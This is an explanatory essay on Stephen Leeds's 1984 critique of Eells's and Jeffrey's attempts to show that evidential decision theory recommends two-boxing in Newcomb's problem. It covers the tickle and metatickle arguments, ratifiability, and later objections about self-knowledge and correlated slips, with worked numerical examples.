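# Leeds's 1984 critique of Eells's and Jeffrey's defences of evidential decision theory

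## Newcomb's problem and the two rules of choice, 1969 to 1981

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results of each option are uncertain. In most versions, you score each possible outcome of an act by how much you want it, multiply each score by a probability and add up the products. You then choose the act with the highest total. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued over which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that you do the act. Causal decision theory holds fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot influence, and so counts only the act's expected effects. The two rules nearly always lead to the same choice in everyday life. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known case where they seem to lead to different choices.

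In "Eells and Jeffrey on Newcomb's Problem" (*Philosophical Studies*, 1984), Stephen Leeds considered whether the evidential and causal rules really recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. In the early 1980s Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey had each argued that an evidential reasoner who takes proper account of their own deliberation will choose exactly as a causal reasoner does. Leeds doubted both arguments. To follow the dispute, readers need to understand the problem, the two rules, and some reasoning about common causes.

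### Two boxes and a predictor

William Newcomb, a physicist, invented the puzzle around 1960, and Nozick heard it in 1963 from a friend at Princeton. In the usual telling, you have two boxes in front of you, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and otherwise left that box empty. You know all this, and that the predictor is very reliable. Nozick gave no figure for the reliability, but asked his readers to imagine a being, perhaps from another planet, that had never to their knowledge predicted one of their choices wrongly.

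| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Decision theorists say that an act "dominates" another when it does better in every state of the world, and it seems obvious that nobody should choose a dominated act. But almost everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million dollars, while almost everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000. Nozick remarked that people found the answer perfectly clear but divided almost evenly over what it was. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

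Dominance reasoning works only if the states are independent of the acts. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, that in either case she would rather have had fun than have studied, and that she should therefore not study. This is plainly a mistake, because studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose passing is worth 5 with fun and 1 without, and failing −2 with fun and −8 without. If she has a 90 per cent chance of passing when she studies and 20 per cent when she does not, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. In Newcomb's problem, whether dominance reasoning applies depends on what "independent" means. The opaque box's contents are causally independent of your choice, since the predictor has already filled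 the box or left it empty, but they are evidentially dependent on it, since your choice is a good sign of what is inside. Schwarz notes that each camp accuses the other of something like the student's error.

### The two rules in formulas

Jeffrey had set out the evidential rule in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where he treated acts as propositions that the agent can make true. That lets an agent assign probabilities to states of the world conditional on an act, just as one assigns a probability to rain conditional on a falling barometer. For an act A and two possible states S₁ and S₂, the evidential expected value is

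V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A & S₂)

Here u(A & S₁) is the utility of doing A when S₁ is the case, which measures how much the agent wants that combination. P(S₁ | A) is the agent's probability for S₁ given that they do A. The total, which Jeffrey called the act's desirability, measures how much the agent would welcome the news that they were going to do A.

The causal expected value differs in one place:

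U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A & S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A & S₂)

The probabilities no longer depend on the act, so the states must be ones the act cannot influence. The student therefore may not use "I pass" as a state. She has to use something like "I would pass only if I studied", which studying does not make true or false. In David Lewis's version of the theory, the states are full hypotheses of this kind about what depends causally on what. If the student has a 20 per cent chance of being someone who passes regardless, a 70 per cent chance of being someone who passes only if she studies, and a 10 per cent chance of being someone who fails regardless, the causal rule again gives 0.1 and −0.6. In a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow contrasts an evidential reasoner, who takes the act that gives the best news about the world, with a causal reasoner, who takes the act that does most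 to improve it.

Now suppose that the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever way people choose. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case through, with money standing in for utility:

V(one box) = 9/10 × $1,000,000 + 1/10 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 1/10 × $1,001,000 + 9/10 × $1,000 = $101,000

Under the evidential rule, one-boxing is better by a wide margin, and it would still be better with a far less accurate predictor. The probability of the million given one-boxing need only exceed its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, so a predictor who was right 50.1 per cent of the time would be accurate enough.

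For the causal rule, let p be your probability that the million is in the box, whatever you go on to do. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the causal reasoner doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is.

### The counterexample to Jeffrey

Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between dominance and Jeffrey's theory, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of Eells's book. Over the next decade several philosophers concluded that Jeffrey's theory was the one that had to change. Robert Stalnaker proposed an early repair in his *Letter to David Lewis* (May 1972). He suggested weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I do A, then S will happen" instead of the probability of S given A,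 because he thought deliberation should compare what will happen under each act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper built a full theory on this suggestion in 1978, and Lewis followed with his own in 1981.

In his 1981 paper, reprinted as Lewis (1988), *Causal decision theory*, Lewis praises the older theory as simple and powerful but objects that it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". His objection depends on the difference between evidence and influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this difference with a coin of unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Likewise, one-boxing is evidence that the box contains the million but doesn't put the money there. On Lewis's view, one-boxers give up $1,000 for evidence of wealth without gaining any wealth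 by doing so, because the box is already full or empty.

In a thought experiment in Schwarz's chapter, a friend who helped to prepare the boxes knows what is in the opaque one and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. If the box is empty, your friend will signal "both", so that you at least get the $1,000. If it is full, your friend will also signal "both". You know the advice in advance, so there seems to be no reason to wait for it before taking both boxes. Oddly, an evidential reasoner would take both boxes on learning that the million was there, and also on learning that it was not, yet takes only one when they don't know. They would even pay a fair sum not to find out, because people who look inside go on to take both boxes, and a good predictor will have foreseen that.

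### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a short answer to this, which Lewis quoted as a taunt: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a predictor that is right nine times in ten, one-boxers get $900,000 on average and two-boxers get $101,000. If the aim is to get as much money as possible, people who follow the causal rule seem to choose badly.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because it was already missing when they chose. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor rewards people in advance for a predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well, but that this is no argument for being irrational. Schwarz compares the problem to a choice between two buttons, marked "blonde" and "dark". If the label matches your hair, you get a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. Nearly everyone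 who presses "blonde" gets rich, but that gives a dark-haired person no reason to press it.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because people already know the colour of their own hair. Someone with dark hair learns nothing new about it from pressing a button, so an evidential reasoner with dark hair would press "dark" as well. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser has no such knowledge in advance, and their choice is the best clue they will get.

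Lewis was a two-boxer, but he argued that the reply should not move a one-boxer. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now give the million only to people it predicts will make whichever choice the evidential rule forbids. If the rule forbids one-boxing, the million almost certainly awaits one-boxers, so one-boxing has the higher evidential value and the rule requires it after all. The same happens if the rule forbids two-boxing. A tie is also impossible, because the predictor would then leave nothing and two-boxing would be ahead by $1,000. Nobody can therefore announce a large reward for evidential irrationality, because the announcement would make the rewarded choice rational by the evidential rule. A one-boxer can thus consistently deny that the rich are ever *predictably* irrational, while a two-boxer can consistently affirm it. Lewis called the result a standoff.

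Some who heard this argument objected that an evidential reasoner might be certain from the start of doing the rational thing, whatever that was, and so infer that there was no million and take both boxes. Lewis answered that a person who is certain what they will do has stopped deliberating, and that someone still deliberating must be unsure of their probabilities, their desires, or the standard of rationality they will follow. He was defending a small technical point, but this kind of self-knowledge became the main issue in Leeds's dispute with Eells and Jeffrey.

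### Smoking, common causes and the tickle

Some more ordinary cases share the structure of Newcomb's problem. They matter because nobody has faced Newcomb's choice, and a theorist might dismiss a counterexample that needs a being from another planet. In one such case, two prisoners who think alike each decide whether to confess. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, but one prisoner's silence is good evidence that the other is silent too. A medical case did the most to shape the evidentialists' defence.

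In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the idea that smoking does not cause lung cancer and that a gene inclines people to both. Fisher was wrong about cancer, but philosophers kept his story as an example, often replacing the gene with a lesion. Suppose you believe the story, enjoy smoking, and fear cancer far more than you enjoy smoking. Stopping would not protect you, but it would be good news, since people without the lesion are less likely to smoke. The evidential rule therefore appears to require you to give up a harmless pleasure.

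Jeffrey assigned probabilities to the case in a later chapter titled *Decision*. He supposed that you have a 30 per cent probability of having the lesion, which he describes as a gene. People with it keep smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2; for people without it, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Your probability of cancer is then 9.3 per cent given that you keep smoking and 2.5 per cent given that you quit. This difference is enough to put quitting ahead by 1.8 on Jeffrey's scale of desirability.

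Next suppose you find out whether you have the lesion. Your probability of cancer is then 20 per cent if you have it and 1 per cent if you don't, whether or not you smoke. In symbols, with C for cancer, L for the lesion and S for smoking, P(C | L & S) = P(C | L), and the same holds when the lesion is absent. The lesion "screens off" smoking from cancer, which means that smoking gives no further evidence of cancer once you know whether you have the lesion. The evidential value of smoking now exceeds that of quitting by 4.2 if you have the lesion and by 4.96 if you don't, so the evidential reasoner chooses to smoke, as the causal reasoner does.

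Smokers in the story have no brain scan, but they may not need one. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to. If it causes smoking only through that urge, a person who notices the urge already has all the evidence about the lesion that smoking could provide. The urge need not be conclusive evidence. If feeling it raises your probability of having the lesion to 80 per cent, your probability of cancer is 16.2 per cent whether or not you smoke. Since smoking would tell you nothing more about the lesion, you may as well smoke and enjoy it. Philosophers call such an urge a "tickle", meaning a sign of the common cause that a person can notice by introspection and that screens off the act from the state.

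The argument's weak point is its assumption that the lesion causes smoking only through an urge you can feel. If the lesion also works in ways you cannot feel, such as by weakening your resolve, two people with the same urge may still differ in whether they smoke, and that difference is evidence about their lesions. The urge then no longer screens off smoking from the lesion, and evidential decision theory can again favour quitting.

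The standard story of Newcomb's problem does not include even an urge. It does not describe what the predictor detected, and the chooser may feel nothing that corresponds to it. Huttegger instead imagines a chooser who feels a literal tickle in the left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. For that chooser, the evidential rule favours two-boxing.

Evidentialists in 1981 could therefore accept one-boxing, argue that one-boxers end up richer, and put up with the charge of managing the news. Or they could try to show that their rule, properly applied, leads to two-boxing, which required finding something to play the same role as the urge in every such problem. Eells and Jeffrey took the second option. Eells proposed the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires for this role, and Jeffrey proposed the agent's final decision.

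## Eells's and Jeffrey's arguments for two-boxing, 1981 to 1983

Eells and Jeffrey thought you should take both boxes, but they wanted to keep the evidential approach rather than adopt the causal rule, which also recommends two-boxing. Skyrms explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that Jeffrey had designed his theory to handle, without causal concepts, cases where states depend on acts. The causal rule brings those concepts back, because you need beliefs about what influences what to apply it. Eells also argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that an evidential solution, if it worked, would have important advantages over a causal one.

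### Eells: beliefs and desires as a tickle

Eells published the argument in a 1981 article and developed it in the book. He started from the tickle defence, which the chapter *A general defense of PMCEU* (2016) illustrates with a lesion that produces a tickle in the taste buds instead of an urge to smoke. PMCEU stands for "principle of maximizing conditional expected utility", Eells's name for the evidential rule.

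But a chooser may feel no tickle at all. Eells therefore looked for something that every rational agent has and can know about, and proposed the agent's own beliefs and desires. For Newcomb's problem, the argument has four premises:

1. A common cause lies behind your choice and the contents of the opaque box. The predictor must have picked up on something about you, perhaps a trait of character, that also leads you to choose as you do.
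2. The common cause affects a rational person's act only through beliefs and desires. It gives the person beliefs and desires in the light of which that act comes out best.
3. You believe that the common cause works in this way.
4. You know what your relevant beliefs and desires are.

The argument requires you to believe its premise about how the common cause works, because the evidential rule uses your own probabilities. If you suspected that the trait also made people reach for one box without thinking, one-boxing would still be evidence to you that the million was there, even if your suspicion were false.

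Let R be a full description of your relevant beliefs and desires. The trait can influence your act only by way of R, so once you know R, your act tells you nothing more about whether you have the trait. The trait is also the only link between your act and the predictor's forecast. Your act therefore tells you nothing more about the forecast, or about the box. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, writes this condition as an equation. With M for "the million is in the box" and A for one-boxing, it becomes

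P(M | A & R) = P(M | not-A & R)

R screens off the act from the box's contents. Philosophers call R a "metatickle" because it plays the role of the tickle but consists of facts about the agent's mind.

The step from the trait to the box also assumes that the common cause and its two effects form a "conjunctive fork", meaning that once you know whether the common cause is present, neither effect is evidence of the other. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, first published in 1986, Eells and Sober defended the evidential rule without this assumption.

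An imaginary group of 1,000 choosers shows how R can remove the correlation. Half have beliefs and desires that usually lead to one-boxing, and half have beliefs and desires that usually lead to two-boxing. A few in each half make the opposite choice. The predictor bases its predictions on the choosers' beliefs and desires, and makes some mistakes.

| Beliefs and desires | One-boxers | One-boxers with the million | Two-boxers | Two-boxers with the million |
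|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually lead to one-boxing | 480 | 432 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Usually lead to two-boxing | 20 | 2 (10%) | 480 | 48 (10%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 434 (86.8%) | 500 | 66 (13.2%) |

You would have good reason to treat one-boxing as a sign of the million if you knew only the bottom row. But if you know which half you belong to, you should use that half's row, where one-boxers and two-boxers have the million equally often.

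For someone whose beliefs and desires make the million 90 per cent likely, the evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

For someone whose beliefs and desires make it 10 per cent likely, they are:

V(one box) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $100,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

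Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 in each case, as it is under the causal rule. The earlier evidential calculation, which favoured one-boxing by $900,000 to $101,000, used a 90 per cent chance of getting the $1,000,000 for one-boxing and a 10 per cent chance for two-boxing. An agent who knows R can't use two different chances, because R fixes a single chance for both acts.

In the chapter *Newcomb's paradox* (2016), Eells concluded that a person can consistently follow the evidential rule and take both boxes. Eells meant the argument to be general. The book first treats an idealised kind of Newcomb case, then weakens the assumptions and allows any finite number of acts and states. It offers two theorems to show that the evidential rule gives the right prescription wherever the causal rule does.

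The basic argument leaves open which beliefs and desires R describes. Huttegger asks whether they are the ones the agent starts with or ones that arise during deliberation, though he grants that Eells discussed several possibilities in the longer versions. The answer matters because Eells's reasoning can change the agent's mind. Someone who has not yet considered R may think one-boxing best. If they then work through the argument, they will think two-boxing best and will no longer act on the beliefs they started with. R can screen something off only if it describes the beliefs the agent acts on.

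### Jeffrey in 1981: the end of deliberation

Jeffrey's 1981 article "The Logic of Decision Defended" answers this question directly. Jeffrey wrote that the preferences I act on correspond to "my credences and desirabilities at the end of deliberation", not to the ones I had at the start. (Credences are degrees of belief.) While you are still undecided, your eventual act would be evidence about the box. By the time you act, your choice depends only on your final beliefs and desires and on the rule you follow. If you know all of these, the act should give you no new information. Huttegger thinks this version does not even need the story about a common cause.

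Jeffrey's claim requires that, by the end of deliberation, neither act would give you any evidence about what is in the box. Suppose that your probability for the million is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. If you think you are equally likely to do either, your overall probability for the million is 0.5, and learning that you will one-box would raise it to 0.9. If you become 99 per cent sure that you will one-box, your overall probability is already 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, so one-boxing would give you almost no further evidence. But if your probability for the million given two-boxing is still 0.1, learning that you will two-box would lower your overall probability to 0.1, and the evidential rule still favours one box by a wide margin. Jeffrey therefore needs the probability given two-boxing to change as well.

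Skyrms points out a further problem, which arises at the very end of deliberation. Once you are certain which act you will perform, the other act has probability zero. Probabilities conditional on that act are then undefined, because the usual formula would divide by zero. The evidential rule therefore assigns no value to the rejected act and cannot be used to compare the two.

### Jeffrey in 1983: ratifiable decisions

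In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey dealt with this by separating the decision from the act. You can be certain of what you have decided without being certain that you will do it, because something may stop you. Jeffrey then proposed that an option is worth choosing if it is "ratifiable", meaning that you would still favour it supposing you had finally decided on it. He called this doctrine "ratificationism" and summed it up as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

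Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, gives a formal definition. Let a* be the final decision to do a, and let Des(a′/a*) be the desirability of doing a′ on the supposition that you have made that decision. The option a counts as ratifiable when no alternative a′ does better on that supposition, so that in every comparison

Des(a/a*) ≥ Des(a′/a*)

You work out these values as you would an ordinary evidential value, except that each probability is conditional on the decision as well as the act. With two possible states,

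Des(a′/a*) = P(S₁ | a′ & a*) × u(a′ & S₁) + P(S₂ | a′ & a*) × u(a′ & S₂)

The right-hand side makes sense only if you might decide on a and yet do a′. Jeffrey therefore assumes, as Rabinowicz explains in *Om ratifikationismen* (1985), that such slips always have some probability, however small. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because the decision is by definition final. In Jeffrey's examples, a stroke might keep a prisoner from confessing as planned, or a secret dose of sodium pentothal, the "truth drug", might make a prisoner confess after deciding not to.

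Rabinowicz works through Newcomb's problem. A decision is normally as good a sign of what the predictor foresaw as the act that follows it. Suppose you have finally decided to take one box, and this makes the million 90 per cent likely whether or not you carry the decision out. Taking one box is now worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Now suppose you have finally decided to take both, which makes the million 10 per cent likely. Taking both is then worth $101,000 and taking one is worth $100,000, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable option.

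These are the same four values as in Eells's argument, but Eells's agent looks inward to find out which pair applies and then compares the two acts. Jeffrey's agent only has to suppose each decision in turn, without needing to find out anything.

### Confessing to the police

Jeffrey applied the test to the prisoner's dilemma in which the two prisoners think alike. Sobel sets out the case with the numbers below, which are the first prisoner's prison terms written as negative numbers, so a higher number is better.

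| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | −4 | 0 |
| You stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing is better for you whatever the other prisoner does, but you are nearly certain that the other prisoner will do the same as you. Confessing therefore has an evidential value close to −4, and staying silent has one close to −1. The evidential rule recommends silence, which Jeffrey considered bad advice.

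To apply the ratifiability test, Jeffrey also assumes that once a prisoner takes a decision of their own as given, whether they carry it out gives them no further evidence about what the other prisoner will do. The values are then approximately as follows.

| Your final decision | What the other almost certainly does | Value of confessing | Value of staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To confess | Confesses | −4 | −10 |
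| To stay silent | Stays silent | 0 | −1 |

Confessing is ratifiable because, once you have decided to confess, you do better by confessing than by staying silent. If you have decided to stay silent, you can expect the other prisoner to stay silent too, but then you would do better to confess and go free, so silence is not ratifiable.

This result depends on the added assumption. Without it, slipping into silence after deciding to confess could be evidence that the other prisoner will also be silent, which might make the slip look attractive. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant of this kind, which led Jeffrey to concede in the same 1983 book that the test does not always give the right answer.

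Even when the assumption holds, the test need not pick out exactly one option. Skyrms describes a "mean demon" who predicts which of two acts you will choose and arranges for you to lose 50 for the first or 100 for the second if the prediction is right, and nothing if it is wrong. Whichever act you decide on, you would then rather do the other, so neither is ratifiable. A "nice demon" rewards you for doing what it predicted, so both acts are ratifiable, even though one pays 1 and the other 2. Rabinowicz reports that Jeffrey suspected something pathological in the beliefs or preferences of anyone with no ratifiable option, but says he cannot see why there should be.

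### A defence and a revision

Sobel calls Eells's argument a *defence* of the evidential rule and Jeffrey's 1983 proposal a *revision* of it. Eells still tells the agent to choose the act with the highest evidential value. He concludes that this act is two-boxing by assuming that the agent is rational, knows their own beliefs and desires, and holds a particular view of how the common cause works. The rule may still recommend one-boxing to a person who is poor at introspection. Eells later wrote that a decision theory should preferably apply to less sophisticated agents too, and Sobel suggests that this may be part of what drew Jeffrey to ratifiability. A person can suppose that they have made a decision without knowing much about their own motives.

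But Jeffrey's agent, unlike Eells's, must set aside a comparison that favours one-boxing. While undecided, the agent can see that one-boxing would be much better news than two-boxing, $900,000 against $101,000 on the figures used here. The old rule therefore recommends taking one box. The new rule compares acts only under the same decision, and these two figures belong to different decisions, so an agent following it never compares them. A committed one-boxer will want to know why the agent should ignore the larger figure.

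It is also unclear whether Jeffrey kept causal concepts out of the theory. Sobel thinks he did, and counts the distinction between decisions and acts as the only new basic notion. Skyrms finds no precise definition of ratifiability in Jeffrey's work and offers a different one. On Skyrms's definition, you suppose that you choose an act, adjust your probabilities for the states to reflect that choice, and then compare all the acts using those fixed probabilities. This definition doesn't need Jeffrey's extra assumption about slips, since an act can no longer change the probability of a state. But to apply it, you must first pick out states that your acts cannot influence, which requires a causal judgement.

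## Leeds's critique of 1984 and the conditions both arguments need

Leeds's eleven-page article *Eells and Jeffrey on Newcomb's problem* (1984) discusses the two arguments together. PhilPeople lists Stephen Leeds as a specialist in metaphysics and the philosophy of physics, retired from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. Eells taught at the Madison campus, but he and Sober did not list Leeds's article among their references in 1986. Neither did Armendt in 1988 or Skyrms in 1990.

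One can test the two arguments independently of Leeds's article by asking how far their assumptions can fail before one-boxing has the higher expected utility. The objections below come from other philosophers or from the arithmetic, not from Leeds.

### How well you must know yourself

Eells's agent uses R, a full description of their own beliefs and desires, to stop the act from being evidence about what is in the box. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's probabilities for the million given one-boxing and two-boxing respectively, taking into account everything the agent knows. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever p₁ − p₂ is more than 0.001, because the extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the gap before any introspection is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. To eliminate one-boxing's advantage, self-knowledge therefore has to remove at least 99.875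 per cent of this gap. If it removed only 99 per cent, a gap of 0.008 would remain and the expected value of one-boxing would be $7,000 higher.

The imaginary group of 1,000 choosers shows how demanding this is. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that you belong to the two-boxing half. One-boxing was 24 times as common in the other half, so it would be evidence that you belong there, raising the probability from 1 per cent to 19.5 per cent. That makes one-boxing worth about $256,000, against about $101,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing is worth more only if you start with a probability of less than about one in 19,000 that you belong to the other half.

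Lewis had already made the general point in 1981, in a passage that Huttegger quotes. Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such people may be unable to tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are before they act, or something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices. Huttegger answers that causal decision theory is demanding too, since its users must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. That is a fair general comparison, but it doesn't help much in Newcomb's problem, where a causal reasoner needs to know only that the choice cannot affect the box's contents.

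Perfect introspection might not be enough either. Huttegger accepts that screening off can fail if you believe the predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you do, and sees nothing obviously irrational in believing this. A chooser who has just heard about the predictor's record might well believe it.

Some versions of the problem rule out Eells's solution by definition. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. One of them is that nothing you know while deliberating should change your probability that the predictor is right, given what you do. With C for "the prediction is correct", B for everything you know and r for the predictor's accuracy,

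P(C | one-boxing & B) = P(C | two-boxing & B) = r

B includes private facts, such as a first inclination to take one box. If you know your beliefs and desires, B also includes R. Suppose R screens off your act, so that the million has the same probability m whichever act you perform. The predictor is then right with probability m if you one-box and 1 − m if you two-box. Neal requires these probabilities to be equal or nearly so, which means m must be at or near one half. So a person with Eells's kind of self-knowledge can't be facing Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it unless the predictor does little or no better than a coin toss.

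Neal thinks it rational to take both boxes in realistic versions of the problem, so he did not choose this condition to favour one-boxers. But if his definition is right, Eells has shown only that some agents never face Newcomb's problem, not what the evidential rule prescribes for those who do.

### A predictor who foresees what you do

Jeffrey's ratifiability test requires less introspection, but it depends on what the predictor can foresee. Two-boxing passed the test on the assumption that whether you carry out your final decision tells you nothing more about the box. That assumption fits a predictor who can foresee decisions but not slips. In the usual story, though, the predictor forecasts which boxes you will take, and a slip changes what you take.

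Suppose a predictor examines you and notices that your left hand is too weak to lift the second box, but you don't know this. The predictor will forecast that you take one box, even if you will decide to take both, and will put the million in the opaque box. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate about acts, including slips, the values are as follows.

| Your final decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
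|---|---|---|
| To take one box | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| To take both boxes | $900,000 | $101,000 |

If you have decided to take both boxes, taking one would still be better by the evidential measure. Two-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, but one-boxing is, so Jeffrey's revised rule now recommends one-boxing, as his old rule did. The causal rule still recommends taking both boxes.

The predictor does not need to be nearly this good at foreseeing slips. Suppose that it normally bases its forecast on your decision, but foresees a fraction s of the slips and in those cases forecasts the act with its usual accuracy. If you have decided to take both boxes, the probability of the million is 0.1 when you carry out the decision and 0.1 + 0.8s when you slip into taking one. The difference is greater than 0.001 when s is greater than one in 800.

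A ratificationist might reply that a slip isn't an option. You cannot decide to take both boxes and then choose to have a weak hand, so it should not matter that a weak hand would be good news. This seems right, but Jeffrey can't easily use it. His test rejects a decision when some other act would have a higher value given that decision, and once the decision is final, the other act can happen only through a slip. If the values of slips don't count, the test has no other value to compare with that of the chosen act.

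### Certainty and the rejected act

Jeffrey relied on slips because the probability of the million given one-boxing is otherwise undefined for an agent who is certain to take both boxes. If the agent instead interprets it by asking, "If I were to take one box, would the million be there?", they are using the kind of conditional that Stalnaker proposed in 1972, and so adopting the causal rule that Eells and Jeffrey hoped to avoid. The box's contents are already fixed, so the answer doesn't depend on the act, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

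Another possibility is to take the limit of the values as the agent approaches certainty. Skyrms says that such a limit is meaningful only relative to an account of how deliberation changes the agent's probabilities. If deliberation changes only how likely the agent thinks each act is, p₁ and p₂ stay at 0.9 and 0.1 throughout, and the limiting values are $900,000 and $101,000. A limit therefore supports two-boxing only if something else brings p₁ and p₂ together.

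Near-certainty alone doesn't remove the correlation. You can be almost sure what you will do, and almost sure that the box is empty, while still thinking that the million is very probably there if you take one box. Skyrms notes that a correlation like Newcomb's can easily survive when the agent is less than completely certain. Whether it does depends on what the agent believes about slips, and a case about slips made Jeffrey retreat.

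### Van Fraassen's prisoners

In Jeffrey's prisoner's dilemma, confessing is ratifiable assuming that one prisoner's failure to carry out a decision is no evidence about what the other does. Van Fraassen suggested a variant without this assumption, in which whatever might stop you from confessing after you have decided to confess is likely to affect the other prisoner in the same way.

If you have decided to confess, the other prisoner, who thinks as you do, has almost certainly decided the same, so you expect four years each. But if you learned that you were going to slip and stay silent, you would expect the other prisoner to slip too, leaving you with one year each. Given the decision to confess, silence is therefore worth about −1 and confessing about −4. The same values apply if you have decided to stay silent. Silence is therefore the only ratifiable option, although Jeffrey remained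 sure that a prisoner should confess.

According to Sobel, Jeffrey still thought in 1981 that ratificationism solved these problems, but had changed his mind by the time he was finishing the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983. In its preface, Jeffrey writes that the new rule gives the right solutions in many of the troublesome cases, but "alas! not all". Sobel suspects that Jeffrey inserted those words at the last moment.

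Jeffrey called van Fraassen's variant the more plausible one, but Sobel disagrees. Changes of mind don't count as slips, so only accidents such as strokes are left, and it is hard to see why a prisoner should expect these to happen to both prisoners or to neither. Sobel adds that the test fails even if the variant is implausible, because one possible case in which the test gives the wrong answer is enough to refute it.

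Newcomb's problem is more exposed to the same objection than the prisoner's dilemma is. It isn't odd for a skilled predictor to notice what might make you slip, as it would be for two prisoners' strokes to coincide. The payoffs also make Newcomb's problem more exposed. If you have decided to confess, a slip into silence looks better than confessing only if it makes the other prisoner's silence more than two-thirds likely, since −10 + 9q exceeds −4 only when q, the probability of that silence, is more than 2/3. In Newcomb's problem, the slip only has to raise the probability of the million by more than 0.001.

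### Are slips random?

Correlated slips also threaten Eells's defence. R is supposed to screen off an agent's *choice*, the intention that ends deliberation, from the contents of the box. But the evidential rule compares acts, and an agent doesn't always perform the act they chose. If slips have causes outside the agent's beliefs and desires, knowing R will not screen them off from the contents.

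Eells and Sober answered in 1986 that a rational agent should regard the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome. They argued that decision theory is for people who think it appropriate to apply standards of rational decision to their problem. Someone who believes that an outside force will make their act fit the correlation, however they deliberate, should not think it appropriate to apply those standards. The evidential rule may give such a person bad advice, but Eells and Sober thought that "poses little threat" to the rule.

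Armendt replied in 1988 by stating exactly what the evidentialist needs, in a condition he called "symmetric fallibility". With A for one-boxing and M for the million being in the box, it is

P(A & choose not-A & R & M) = P(not-A & choose A & R & M)

together with the same equation for an empty box. The left side is the probability that the box is full and you choose both boxes but end up with one. The right side is the probability that the box is full and you choose one but end up with both. If the two kinds of slip balance in this way, for full boxes and for empty ones, they cancel out, and an act is no better evidence about the box than a choice is.

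Suppose 1,000 people share the same beliefs and desires, which make the million 10 per cent likely. Of these people, 100 choose one box and 900 choose both. Exactly one person slips. This person has a full box and chooses both, but takes only one.

| | Full boxes | Empty boxes | Share with the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose one box | 10 | 90 | 10.0% |
| Chose both boxes | 90 | 810 | 10.0% |
| Took one box | 11 | 90 | 10.9% |
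| Took both boxes | 89 | 810 | 9.9% |

By the figures in the last two rows, one-boxing is worth about $108,900 and two-boxing about $100,000. One unbalanced slip in 1,000 choices is enough to make the evidential rule recommend taking one box. If another person with a full box slipped in the opposite direction, both rows would return to 10 per cent.

Strictly, a weaker condition than exact symmetry is enough for the evidentialist. Slips may favour one act over the other, as long as they do so to the same extent whether the box is full or empty. Armendt also states a condition of this kind, but knows of no better argument for it than for exact symmetry.

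Van Fraassen's prisoners violate symmetric fallibility. The two prisoners tend to slip the same way, so when the other prisoner confesses, slips into confessing should be more common than slips into silence. Armendt denies that it is irrational to believe that slips follow such a pattern. He agrees that decision theory has little to offer someone who thinks that only one act is possible however they deliberate, but says that slips can be far from random without making any act inevitable.

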